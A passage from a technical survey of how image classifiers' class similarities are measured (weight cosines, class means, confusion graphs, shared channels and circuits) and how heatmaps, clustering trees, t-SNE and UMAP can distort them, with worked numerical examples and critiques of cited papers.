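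Under plain gradient descent, the cross-entropy loss leaves the mean weight vector unchanged. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_j$ is $(q_j - t_j)\,h$, where $t_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The $q_j$ and the $t_j$ each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero over the classes. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for every weight, can shift the mean. Subtracting the mean has no downside, so it is worth doing whichever optimiser was used.

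### The freedom to rescale features

Even after the weights are centred, the cosine between two classes depends on how the features are scaled. Halving the second feature on every image and doubling every class's weight on it leaves all the logits unchanged. But the three weight vectors in the example become (2, 2), (2, −2) and (−4, 0), and the cosine of the first two drops from 0.6 to 0.

Such a change is plausible. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, so a network can shrink a feature in its earlier layers and compensate in the last one.

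Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus analysed this freedom in recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). These systems predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. The user vector corresponds to a classifier's feature vector, and the item vector to a class weight vector. Practitioners then compare items by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

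The researchers solved two versions of the training problem exactly. The first penalises only the product of the two sets of vectors. Any rescaling is then an equally good solution, so the cosines are arbitrary. In a special case with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so each item resembles only itself.

The second version penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, as weight decay does. This fixes the scale, so the solution is unique except for rotations. Rotations don't change angles, so the cosines are unique too. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best guide to meaning. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, and the similarity matrices differed greatly between rescalings, even without extreme choices of rescaling.

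An ordinary image classifier is closer to the second version, because weight decay normally applies to both the last layer and the earlier ones. So its weight cosines are probably not arbitrary in the strict sense. But Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers often have different penalties and each combination implies an unintended scaling.

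Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault, not the cosine. If a model scales its vectors to length one during training, as CLIP does, training adjusts the cosine directly. Scaling them after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary factors have already changed the angles. Bouhsine accepts the criticism for models trained on plain dot products, which include most ImageNet classifiers.

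The reply also overstates what normalisation achieves. Its proof fixes only the length of the item vectors and concludes that this rules out any rescaling of the features. That conclusion fails when there are fewer classes than features. Holding 1,000 class vectors at length one puts 1,000 conditions on 2,048 scale factors, so many rescalings still satisfy them all. CLIP avoids this problem because it also fixes the length of the image vectors, and its training images supply far more conditions than there are features.

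Rescaling does not change the logits, so the score correlation stays the same. In the example it was 0 all along, and halving the second feature brought the cosine to 0 as well. The two matched because the second feature had a variance of 4, so halving it gave both features a variance of 1 and turned $\Sigma$ into the identity matrix. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, describes this operation, called whitening, as one way to choose a standard set of coordinates. With whitened features, the weight cosine equals the logit correlation. However, whitening needs images to estimate $\Sigma$, so the measure now depends on data.

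As one remedy, Steck and colleagues suggest applying cosine similarity to the model's predictions instead of its learned vectors. For a classifier, that means going back to the scores.

Cain also tested how much a hidden change of coordinates can matter, using a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Cain multiplied the network's feature vectors by an invertible matrix and built the inverse into the last layer, so every prediction stayed the same. The cosines between images changed by 0.05 on average, and each image kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours (an overlap score of 0.72). Because Cain chose the matrix, the experiment shows that cosines can change without any change in behaviour, but not how far they are from the whitened values after ordinary training. Researchers can measure that difference for any given model by computing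 both.

### Directions the last layer ignores

ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 classes. Its last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums, which can respond to at most 1,000 independent directions in feature space. At least 1,048 directions remain along which a feature vector can move without changing any logit. Together they form the null space of the weight matrix:

$$W(h + v) = Wh \quad \text{whenever } Wv = 0$$

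Feature components in the null space can change the cosine between two class means, but not between two weight vectors, which are at right angles to the null space by definition. For example, if the example classifier has a third feature to which every class assigns weight zero, two classes with (already centred) means (2, 1, 5) and (2, −1, 5) have a cosine of 28/30, or 0.93. Changing the second mean to (2, −1, −5) lowers the cosine to −0.73 but leaves the average logits the same.

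In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) examined whether real networks keep anything meaningful in these directions. They took 10,000 feature vectors per model, drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and removed the null-space part, which does not affect the logits. They then used a fitted linear map to translate the vectors into CLIP's space and measured how much the removal changed their angle to the embedding of a sentence naming the correct class. A large change means that the network had computed information about the class that its last layer did not use.

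The change was typically below one degree in DinoViT, a vision transformer. It was larger and more variable in ResNet-50, which the researchers conclude leaks class information into its null space. The supplement to *Make it SING* confirms that null-space changes barely affect the logits, whereas random changes of the same size do affect them.

The comparison between the models is less reliable. In the supplement's code, DinoViT's feature vector has 1,024 numbers. With 1,000 classes, that leaves as few as 24 null directions, against 1,048 in ResNet-50, so DinoViT may show a smaller change partly because there was so little to remove. But the result for ResNet-50 doesn't depend on the comparison, and it means that a map of ResNet-50's class means can include similarities and differences that don't affect its answers.

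Three kinds of change thus leave every prediction alone, and the measures differ in which of them they survive.

| Measure | Same vector added to all class weights | Features rescaled, weights adjusted to match | Features moved within the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | changes | changes | same |
| Weight cosine, mean weight vector subtracted | same | changes | same |
| Class-mean cosine | same | changes | changes |
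| Logit correlation | changes | same | same |
| Logit correlation, image's mean logit subtracted | same | same | same |

The measure in the last row is the only one that depends solely on the classifier's probabilities and the choice of images. This makes it the better choice for studying how the classifier behaves, when suitable images are available. Class means are still useful for other purposes, such as reusing the features with a new last layer, which might use information that the old one ignored.

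### Comparing the weights with the errors

If weight cosines capture which classes a classifier treats as similar, they should be higher for pairs it confuses more often. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) tested this on eight networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and a hybrid. They trained all eight on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

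Two graphs were built for each network, with the classes as nodes. In the first, the strength of a link is the cosine between the two classes' weight vectors, rescaled from 0 to 1. In the second, it is the rate at which the network confuses the two classes, averaged over both directions. A third kind of graph, the same for all networks, bases its links on distances between classes in WordNet.

A graph with 100 classes has 4,950 possible links, so the researchers removed most of the links from each graph. They first divided the classes into groups with a clustering algorithm, or kept them all in one group. Within each group they kept only the maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects all the group's classes without forming a loop. This leaves 99 links when all 100 classes are in one group.

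Their first measure, similarity depth, describes how specific the remaining links are. It is the average depth, over all linked pairs, of the most specific WordNet entry that covers both classes. Depth is counted in levels from the top entry, "entity", which has depth 1. The most specific entry covering both a golden retriever and a garbage truck is "whole", at depth 4. For two kinds of hunting dog, it is at depth 15. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 100 classes.

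| Source of the links | One group | Groups from Louvain clustering | Groups from affinity propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (three distance formulas) | 8.52–8.56 | 8.59–8.96 | 8.90–9.05 |
| Eight trained networks | 7.08–7.64 | 7.32–7.70 | 6.66–7.68 |
| DINOv2 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 7.60 |
| CLIP | 7.82 | 7.79 | 7.87 |

The networks' links between classes come within about one or two levels of the links based on WordNet. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, does at least as well as most of the networks trained on the class labels. Filus and colleagues compared averaged features instead of weights for DINOv2 and CLIP, which have no last layer for these classes.

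The paper treats an average depth of 7 to 8 as a sign of specific, detailed similarity. For animals, a link at this depth is not very specific. On the path from "entity" to golden retriever, depth 7 is "animal" and depth 8 is "chordate". For vehicles, the same depths are "container" and "wheeled vehicle". WordNet also divides dogs far more finely than trucks, so a few links between dog breeds can raise the average considerably. The paper does not report the average depth for randomly chosen links, which would show how much of the depth is due to the choice of classes.

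Differences between the networks are also small. With one group, the highest and lowest values are 0.56 apart, while changing only the clustering method changes MaxViT's value by 0.75. The ranking also depends on the method, as the vision transformer ViT-B is first of the eight networks with one group and fourth with affinity propagation.

The second measure, graph compliance, compares the weights with the errors directly. If $E_s$ is the set of links in one graph and $E_t$ the set in the other, the strict version is the share of the first graph's links that also occur in the second:

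$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\lvert E_s \cap E_t \rvert}{\lvert E_s \rvert}$$

If we start from the error graph, this measure gives the share of the main confusions that the weights account for. If we start from the weight graph, it gives the share of the closest pairs of weight vectors whose classes the network confuses. A looser version counts a link if the second graph connects the same two classes by a path of any length.

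The main finding is that compliance rises with similarity depth, meaning that a network's weights match its errors more often when the weights link classes that are close in WordNet. The trend is clearer when one starts from the weight graph. Filus and colleagues conclude that one can partly infer such a network's errors from its weights, without running it on any images.

The evidence for the trend is thin. The paper shows it in two scatter plots, with no correlation coefficient and no chance level. With eight networks, a correlation must exceed 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The pattern could also come from differences in how far training had progressed. The researchers report that similarity depth rises quickly early in training and later declines, and in the experiments described earlier, Filus and Żarski found a similar rise and fall in the agreement between weights and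 errors. Networks that stopped training at different stages could therefore show the trend even if neither quantity affects the other.

The missing chance levels are easy to estimate. Two unrelated trees that each connect 100 classes with 99 links share about 2% of their links, because 99 is 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs. Strict compliance well above 2% would therefore show real agreement between weights and errors, whether or not it rises with depth. The looser version has a much higher chance level, which depends on the grouping. If the second graph has ten equal groups, a random pair of classes falls within one of them 9% of the time. With three equal groups, the figure is about a third. With one group, every network scores 100% because every pair falls within it. Scores from different groupings are therefore not comparable.

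### Shared channels and shared circuits

Weights and class means describe the end of the network. Comparing which parts of the network two classes use can show whether they already share processing at earlier stages.

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, in *ChannelExplorer*, do this with channels, the small grids of values that each layer of a convolutional network computes. For each image they reduce every channel in a layer to one number, its overall strength. They keep the strongest channels, up to a chosen share $\eta$ of the total. If $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the sets kept for two images, the similarity is their Jaccard overlap:

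$$J = \frac{\lvert S_a \cap S_b \rvert}{\lvert S_a \cup S_b \rvert}$$

This overlap is the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Averaging it over pairs of images gives the similarity of two classes. The result depends heavily on $\eta$, the fraction of channels kept. Two random sets have an expected overlap of about $\eta/(2-\eta)$, which is 0.11 if one keeps a fifth of the channels and 0.33 if one keeps half.

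The method produced groups of fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects when applied to 50 ImageNet classes in a late layer of the convolutional network InceptionV3. It also works on networks that do not classify objects, such as one that learned to tell real high-resolution photographs from artificially sharpened ones. That network's last convolutional layers responded similarly to orangutans and Persian cats, and to coral reefs and cliffs. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues suggest that the network relies on texture, fur in the first pair and stone-like surfaces in the second.

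A shared channel is limited evidence of similarity, because a channel can respond strongly without influencing the network's answer. The researchers found InceptionV3 channels that respond to the border or a corner of the picture regardless of its content. If such a channel responds strongly enough to be selected, it counts as shared by every pair of classes. Removing 74% of the channels in the layer lowered the network's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.500 to 0.498. The tool also ignores signs, so two classes that drive a channel strongly in opposite directions count as sharing it. The similarity matrix is hard to read beyond about 50 images, so the method suits close study of a few classes better than a map of a thousand.

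In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) measure what the network needs to recognise a class, rather than what is active. Their method, Vi-CD, works on vision transformers, where each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. A connection is one component's contribution to a later component's input. The circuit for a class is a small set of connections that is enough to recognise that class.

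To find the circuit for a class such as zebras, they take 128 zebra photographs that the model classifies correctly and use software to erase the zebra from a copy of each and fill in the background. One connection at a time, they then replace what the connection carries for the original photograph with what it carries for the copy. If this barely lowers the zebra logit, they leave the connection out of the circuit. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the target class.

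Related classes shared more of their circuits, again measured by Jaccard overlap. In a version of CLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped much more with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench, and the circuit for revolvers was closest to those for rifles. Shared backgrounds are unlikely to explain this, because the original and the copy have the same background. Connections that carry only background therefore do not affect the test and are excluded from the circuit.

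The circuit found for a single class varies with the images used to find it. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class with different samples of images, two circuits for the same class had an overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8. For circuits of equal size, that is 75% to 89% of their connections in common. Pooled over classes, 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs. The overlap between two different classes should therefore be compared with 0.6 to 0.8 rather than 1.

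The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. Some of it must also be sampling noise, since the overlap between runs rose steadily as they increased the number of images from 8 to 128. Comparing only the connections that appear in every run for a class reduces this noise. Dog breeds still shared far more of these connections with one another than with unrelated classes.

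## Turning similarities into a picture

A class similarity matrix for ImageNet-1k covers 499,500 pairs of classes, too many to read one at a time. A heatmap shows every value as a coloured cell, but someone has to choose the order of the rows. A scatter plot shows the classes, or their images, as dots on a plane, but it distorts most of the similarity values.

### Sorting a matrix with a tree

A heatmap with its classes in alphabetical order usually looks like noise, because that order scatters similar classes. These invented similarities between five classes are a small example.

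| | dogsled | husky | lorry | snowmobile | wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogsled | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| husky | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| lorry | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| snowmobile | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| wolf | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Hierarchical clustering finds a better order by building a tree from the bottom up. Each class starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two most similar groups. Complete linkage, a common rule for comparing groups with several members, uses the similarity of the least similar pair of classes, one from each group.

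1. Husky and wolf have the highest similarity in the table, 0.8, so they join first.
2. Dogsled and snowmobile join at 0.7.
3. Three groups remain. The dogsled and snowmobile group has a similarity of 0.2 with lorry (the lower of 0.2 and 0.4) and 0.1 with the husky and wolf group (the lowest of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). Lorry therefore joins dogsled and snowmobile.
4. The last two groups join at 0, the similarity of lorry to both husky and wolf.

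The heatmap then lists the classes in the order in which they hang from the tree.

| | wolf | husky | dogsled | snowmobile | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| husky | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| dogsled | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| snowmobile | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| lorry | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The high values now lie along the diagonal. Alsallakh and colleagues sorted their matrices with complete linkage. Their largest examples needed about 2 GB of memory and a few minutes on an ordinary processor. The method worked consistently when the similarities had a nearly normal distribution, which is one reason they preferred logits and ranks to probabilities.

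The tree does not fix a single order. At each join, either group can come first, so a tree of five classes allows $2^4 = 16$ orders and a tree of 1,000 classes allows $2^{999}$, or about $5 \times 10^{300}$. The order husky, wolf, lorry, snowmobile, dogsled fits the example tree as well as the order above, but it puts wolf beside lorry, with a similarity of 0, and husky and dogsled at opposite ends. Neighbouring rows can therefore represent very different classes, so some programs search for the order that puts the most similar classes side by side.

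The linkage rule also affects the tree. Single linkage compares groups by their most similar pair instead. It would join the husky and wolf group to the dogsled and snowmobile group at 0.6, and lorry would join last, on its own. The main division would then separate lorry from everything else, whereas complete linkage separated animals from vehicles. One way to measure how well each tree fits is to correlate the level at which each pair of classes joins with the pair's actual similarity. The correlation is 0.79 for complete linkage and 0.74 for single linkage, so the two trees fit about equally well. Alsallakh and colleagues recommend trying several linkage rules and ordering algorithms, and a division that appears under only one of them deserves little trust.

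### What a tree hides

A tree of 1,000 classes has 999 joins, so it can show at most 999 different levels of similarity for 499,500 pairs of classes. In the example, husky is connected to both dogsled and lorry only at the last join. The tree therefore shows husky as equally unlike both, although its actual similarity is 0.6 to dogsled and 0 to lorry.

Alsallakh and colleagues call a set of similar classes a split group when the tree places them in separate branches. In their celebrity data, some actors appear mostly in monochrome photographs. The classifier gave these men and women similar scores, but the tree's first division was by gender, so they ended up in separate branches. The heatmap still showed the connection as dense blocks far from the diagonal. The 0.6 for husky and dogsled is a single-cell block of this kind.

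The tree scatters the members of some groups, such as celebrities who usually wear glasses, too widely for the group to show up. Fuzzy clustering did recover the glasses wearers. It treats each row of the matrix as a list of features and gives every class a degree of membership in every group, so a man with glasses can belong both with the other men and with the women who wear glasses. It also recovered a group of celebrities of Asian ethnicity. The glasses group later exposed a weakness of the classifier.

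A maximum spanning tree, which Filus and colleagues used to compare weights with errors, keeps some of the links that hierarchical clustering hides. The algorithm goes through the links from strongest to weakest and keeps each one that does not close a loop. For the five classes, it keeps husky–wolf (0.8), dogsled–snowmobile (0.7), husky–dogsled (0.6) and snowmobile–lorry (0.4). These links form a chain from wolf to lorry, in which the dogsled connects the animals to the vehicles.

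But a spanning tree of 1,000 classes keeps only 999 links, or 0.2% of the total. Within a tight cluster of 118 dog breeds, it keeps at most 117 of 6,903 links, so most pairs of very similar breeds have no line between them. A missing line is therefore poor evidence that two classes differ. The tree also has to connect every class to something, even when the best link is weak, so a line means little until the reader checks its strength.

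### Too many classes for a plane

The simplest projection is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the two perpendicular directions in which the points vary most and plots each point's position along them.

A two-dimensional map cannot accurately show the distances between 1,000 classes if they are all about equally far apart, as they tend to become late in training. At most three points on a plane can be equally far apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four points come closest when they form a square, where the longest distance is 1.41 times the shortest. Placing 1,000 points at equal distances requires 999 dimensions.

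A short argument shows how large the error becomes. Let the smallest distance between any two of 1,000 dots be 1, and draw a circle of diameter 1 around each dot. The circles do not overlap. If the largest distance between two dots is $D$, all the circles together have an outline no more than $D + 1$ across, and such a shape has at most the area of a circle of that diameter. So

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{\pi}{4} \le \frac{\pi}{4}(D+1)^2$$

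and $D$ is at least 30.6. In any drawing of 1,000 equally distant classes, some pair is therefore more than 30 times as far apart as some other pair, although all the true distances are the same.

A thousand equally distant points vary by the same amount in all 999 directions, so a two-dimensional PCA plot captures only 2/999, or 0.2%, of their variation. PCA programs report this share, and a very low value is a warning that the plot shows almost nothing.

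### How t-SNE works

The method called t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) does not try to preserve distances. It tries to keep each point's neighbours near it. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure in full. For each point $x_i$, it first converts the distances to all other points into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_k - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

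The number $\sigma_i$ determines how far the neighbourhood of point $i$ reaches. Suppose three other points are at distances 1, 2 and 3. With $\sigma_i = 1$ their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With $\sigma_i = 2$ they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

The user controls $\sigma_i$ indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}}$$

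If the probability is spread evenly over 30 points, the perplexity is exactly 30. In the example it is 1.7 for the smaller $\sigma_i$ and 2.8 for the larger. The algorithm finds, for each point, the $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen perplexity. Points in sparse regions get a larger $\sigma_i$ and points in dense regions a smaller one, which removes much of the information about density. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives one value per pair:

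$$P_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The dots on the page, $y_1$ to $y_n$, have similar values, but with a different formula:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l}\left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This function falls off more slowly with distance than the exponential. Points that are moderately far apart in the data can therefore end up very far apart on the page, which makes room for the close neighbours. The slower fall-off also widens the gaps between clusters.

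Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to make the two sets of values agree. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{i \ne j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Each pair's term has the weight $P_{ij}$, so drawing true neighbours far apart adds a lot to the sum, while a wrong distance between two points that are not neighbours adds little. The program starts from some initial positions and improves them in small steps until no small step helps, because no formula gives the best layout directly. A different start can therefore lead to a different picture.

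UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) follows a similar plan. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes both methods as building a graph of neighbours and then laying it out, with linked points attracting each other and unlinked points repelling each other if they come too close. In UMAP, the user sets the number of neighbours instead of the perplexity, and UMAP drops all other links. It also subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before calculating link strength, so even an isolated point has one link of full strength. Its layout minimises a cross-entropy, which explicitly penalises drawing unlinked points close together.

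### One picture, very different similarities

Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show how strong the clusters in the data are. This is because adding the same amount $C$ to every squared distance leaves $p_{j|i}$ unchanged, since the numerator and the denominator are both multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. In the example with three neighbours, adding 10 to the squared distances changes the distances from 1, 2 and 3 to 3.3, 3.7 and 4.4. The furthest neighbour was three times as far away as the nearest and is now only 1.3 times as far, yet the probabilities are the same. Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change the probabilities either, because $\sigma_i$ adjusts.

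When class weight vectors have length one, the squared distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos(w_i, w_j)$, so classes with a higher cosine similarity are closer together.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine within a group | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Cosine between groups | 0 | 0 |
| Squared distance within a group | 0.8 | 1.988 |
| Squared distance between groups | 2 | 2 |
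| Silhouette score | 0.37 | 0.003 |

The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for groups with almost no separation. The second classifier's squared distances are the first classifier's multiplied by 0.01, plus 1.98. t-SNE can therefore produce exactly the same plots for both, even though the second has almost lost its class structure. Heatmaps of the two classifiers on the same colour scale would show the difference.

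The general theorem applies to any dataset, however it is divided into groups. For every factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with the same set of t-SNE plots but a silhouette score reduced by that factor. Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the original's. The impostor keeps the distances in the same order, so each point has the same nearest neighbours, but the plot is misleading about how much closer those neighbours are than the other points.

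t-SNE pictures are also unstable when the distances between points are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally distant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes led to very different t-SNE pictures. The researchers also prove that data this close to equidistant can yield every picture t-SNE can produce. If a classifier's classes are nearly equidistant, small chance differences in training could therefore determine what the map looks like.

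A single point can also hide clusters in a plot. The researchers drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters correctly. When they added one point at the centre of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The new point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others. This is possible in high dimensions, but on a plane a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. A class whose vector lies close to the average of all classes could have the same effect on a class map.

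t-SNE can also hide how isolated a point is. According to another of the theorems, in a t-SNE plot of many points, the gap between one point and the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme that point is in the data. In practice the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the width. In a set of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate records. A class unlike all others would similarly tend to land beside another class, falsely suggesting that the two are similar.

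The theorems apply only to t-SNE. In the researchers' experiments, UMAP also drew the cell data and its impostor alike, apart from the positions of the clusters. It was just as unstable when distances were nearly equal, but handled a single central point better. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly such a constant, so t-SNE can find clusters that the noise has made faint, though for the same reason it makes faint clusters look strong.

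### How readers go wrong

Scientists often read more into projections than the methods support. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business for *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*. Scientists most often used projections to compare clusters, which they did in 46 papers, and in 34 papers they gave meaning to whole regions or axes of the plot.

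Many of these readings were unsound. Cashman and colleagues found that papers often interpreted the distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve those distances. Some papers put labels and grid lines on t-SNE or UMAP plots, whose axes have no meaning, and one treated the four quadrants of its plot as four clusters. Others looked for clusters with PCA, which is less suited to finding them. Cashman and colleagues did not count how often each mistake occurred, and they examined only 71 of the more than 50,000 papers their search returned. They also excluded computer science, so their review is only indirect evidence about how machine learning researchers read their own maps.

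Another common mistake is to colour the dots by class and prefer the projection that separates the colours best. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, object that this assumes the classes are separate in the original data, when a class may form several clusters or share one with other classes. If images of huskies and wolves overlap in feature space, a plot that shows the overlap faithfully scores worse by this standard than one that pulls them apart.

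One way to check a plot is to compute a separation score, between 0 and 1, for every pair of classes, once in the original feature space and once in the plot. The difference between the two scores measures how much the projection distorted that pair's separation. If husky and wolf score 0.3 in feature space and 0.9 in the plot, the plot exaggerates their separation by 0.6. Averaging all such exaggerations and subtracting the result from 1 gives Label-Continuity. Doing the same for pairs that the plot draws too close together gives Label-Trustworthiness. The differences for individual pairs are also useful, because they form a class-by-class matrix of the plot's errors.

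Researchers usually judge projection plots by their class labels, which is defensible when the classes are well defined. *MAPLE* (2026), which presents a projection method, uses labels this way on datasets such as handwritten digits. The same justification does not apply to ImageNet's dog breeds, which are less clearly defined.

van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest checking the graph of neighbours before drawing anything. For each point, they calculate its precision, the share of its total link strength that goes to points of the same class. Low precision means that the classes already mix in the graph, so no layout based on that graph can be expected to separate them. If the precision is high but the plot still mixes the classes, the layout is at fault.

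### What t-SNE and UMAP do well

The plots can still be useful. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE draws round, well-separated clusters in the data as clusters. The best evidence on how people read such plots comes from *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 60 people plots of eight datasets made with twelve projection methods. All the dots were grey, and participants drew a line around the clusters they saw.

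| Task | UMAP | t-SNE | Average of all twelve methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | 89% | 85% | 69% |
| Find the cluster a given point belongs to | 86% | 85% | 67% |
| Find the cluster nearest to a given one | 44% | – | 32% |
| Find the densest cluster | – | – | 29% |

The percentages are precision, the share of the selected points that belonged to the right cluster. UMAP and t-SNE did best on the first two tasks. UMAP also had the highest precision for finding the nearest cluster, but 44% is poor. The datasets had three to eight clusters, so choosing one of the others at random would have been right about 28% of the time.

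The high scores come from favourable conditions. Xia and colleagues picked datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one projection, and treated the classes as the true clusters, an assumption that Jeon and colleagues criticise. In a preliminary study, 20 other people chose the best settings for each method after learning how many classes there were. The experiment therefore shows that people can find real clusters in a well-tuned plot, but not how often they would see clusters in data that have none. The datasets also had far fewer than 1,000 classes.

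*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares t-SNE and UMAP with two newer methods, densMAP and UMATO, on a simple two-dimensional dataset. All the clusters remain visible in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, but the newer methods preserve distances and densities better. Even they can't place more than three classes at equal distances from one another in a two-dimensional plot.

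### Measuring the distortion

Two standard measures compare each point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the data with its $k$ nearest neighbours on the page. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives the formula for the first, called trustworthiness:

$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in F_i}\left(r(i,j) - k\right)$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$, those that are among its $k$ nearest on the page but not in the data, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the data. With $k = 10$, a false neighbour that is 11th nearest in the data adds 1 to the sum, and one that is 500th nearest adds 490. The second measure, continuity, uses the same formula with the page and the data swapped, so it penalises missing neighbours, which are close in the data but not on the page. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*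 (2023) describes trustworthiness as more important than continuity when people interpret a plot, especially for small neighbourhoods.

A map can have high trustworthiness and still show many false neighbours. Suppose a map has 1,000 classes, and one of the ten nearest neighbours it shows for each class is really that class's 500th nearest. The sum is then 490,000, but trustworthiness is still 0.95. Placing the dots at random gives about 0.5, so the useful range is about 0.5 to 1.

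Both measures look only at small neighbourhoods, so they can't detect a wrong arrangement of whole clusters. The Class Angular Distortion Index, which Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, introduce, does so by measuring angles. It takes one point $i$ from one class and two points $j$ and $k$ from another, and compares the angle at $i$ in the data, $\theta_X$, with the same angle on the page, $\theta_Y$:

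$$\mathrm{CADI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j,k)}\left(\cos\theta_X - \cos\theta_Y\right)^2$$

$N$ is the number of triplets, and 0 is a perfect score. The angle measures how wide one class looks from another. Suppose that, seen from an image of a lorry, two wolf images are 10 degrees apart in feature space but 60 degrees apart in the plot. The cosines are 0.98 and 0.5, so the triplet adds 0.24 to the sum. The wolves in the plot are either too spread out or too near the lorries. Checking every triplet would take too long, so Gunaratne and colleagues sample 40 per point. The index can also be calculated separately for each pair of classes to find which parts of a plot are inaccurate.

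Gunaratne and colleagues tested the new index on points from five nested spheres. A UMAP plot that split the spheres into separate blobs had the best silhouette score. A random projection scored best on Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity, which were calculated from the class centres, because all five centres coincide. A plot that better preserved the nesting scored best on the new index, but it came from a method they had trained to minimise that index, so its first place is unsurprising. The index also gives more weight to large classes. It needs at least two points per class, so a map with one dot per class would have to use broader groups, such as dogs and vehicles, instead.

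Running a projection several times is another check, though a weak one. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers in some datasets change from run to run, while plots of other datasets are extremely stable even though they fit noise. Repeated runs can therefore show that a group is unreliable, but they can't rule out that a stable group is an artefact.

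The safest way to use a t-SNE or UMAP plot of classes is to find possible close neighbours and then look them up in the similarity matrix. If husky and dogsled are adjacent on the plot, the husky row gives their similarity and shows whether dogsled ranks second or four-hundredth. This check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the projection. Gaps between clusters and cluster sizes don't indicate how similar or how varied the classes are, so claims about either need numbers from the matrix or the feature vectors. Classes that are far apart on the plot may still be similar, because a plane doesn't have room to place all of a class's neighbours near it.

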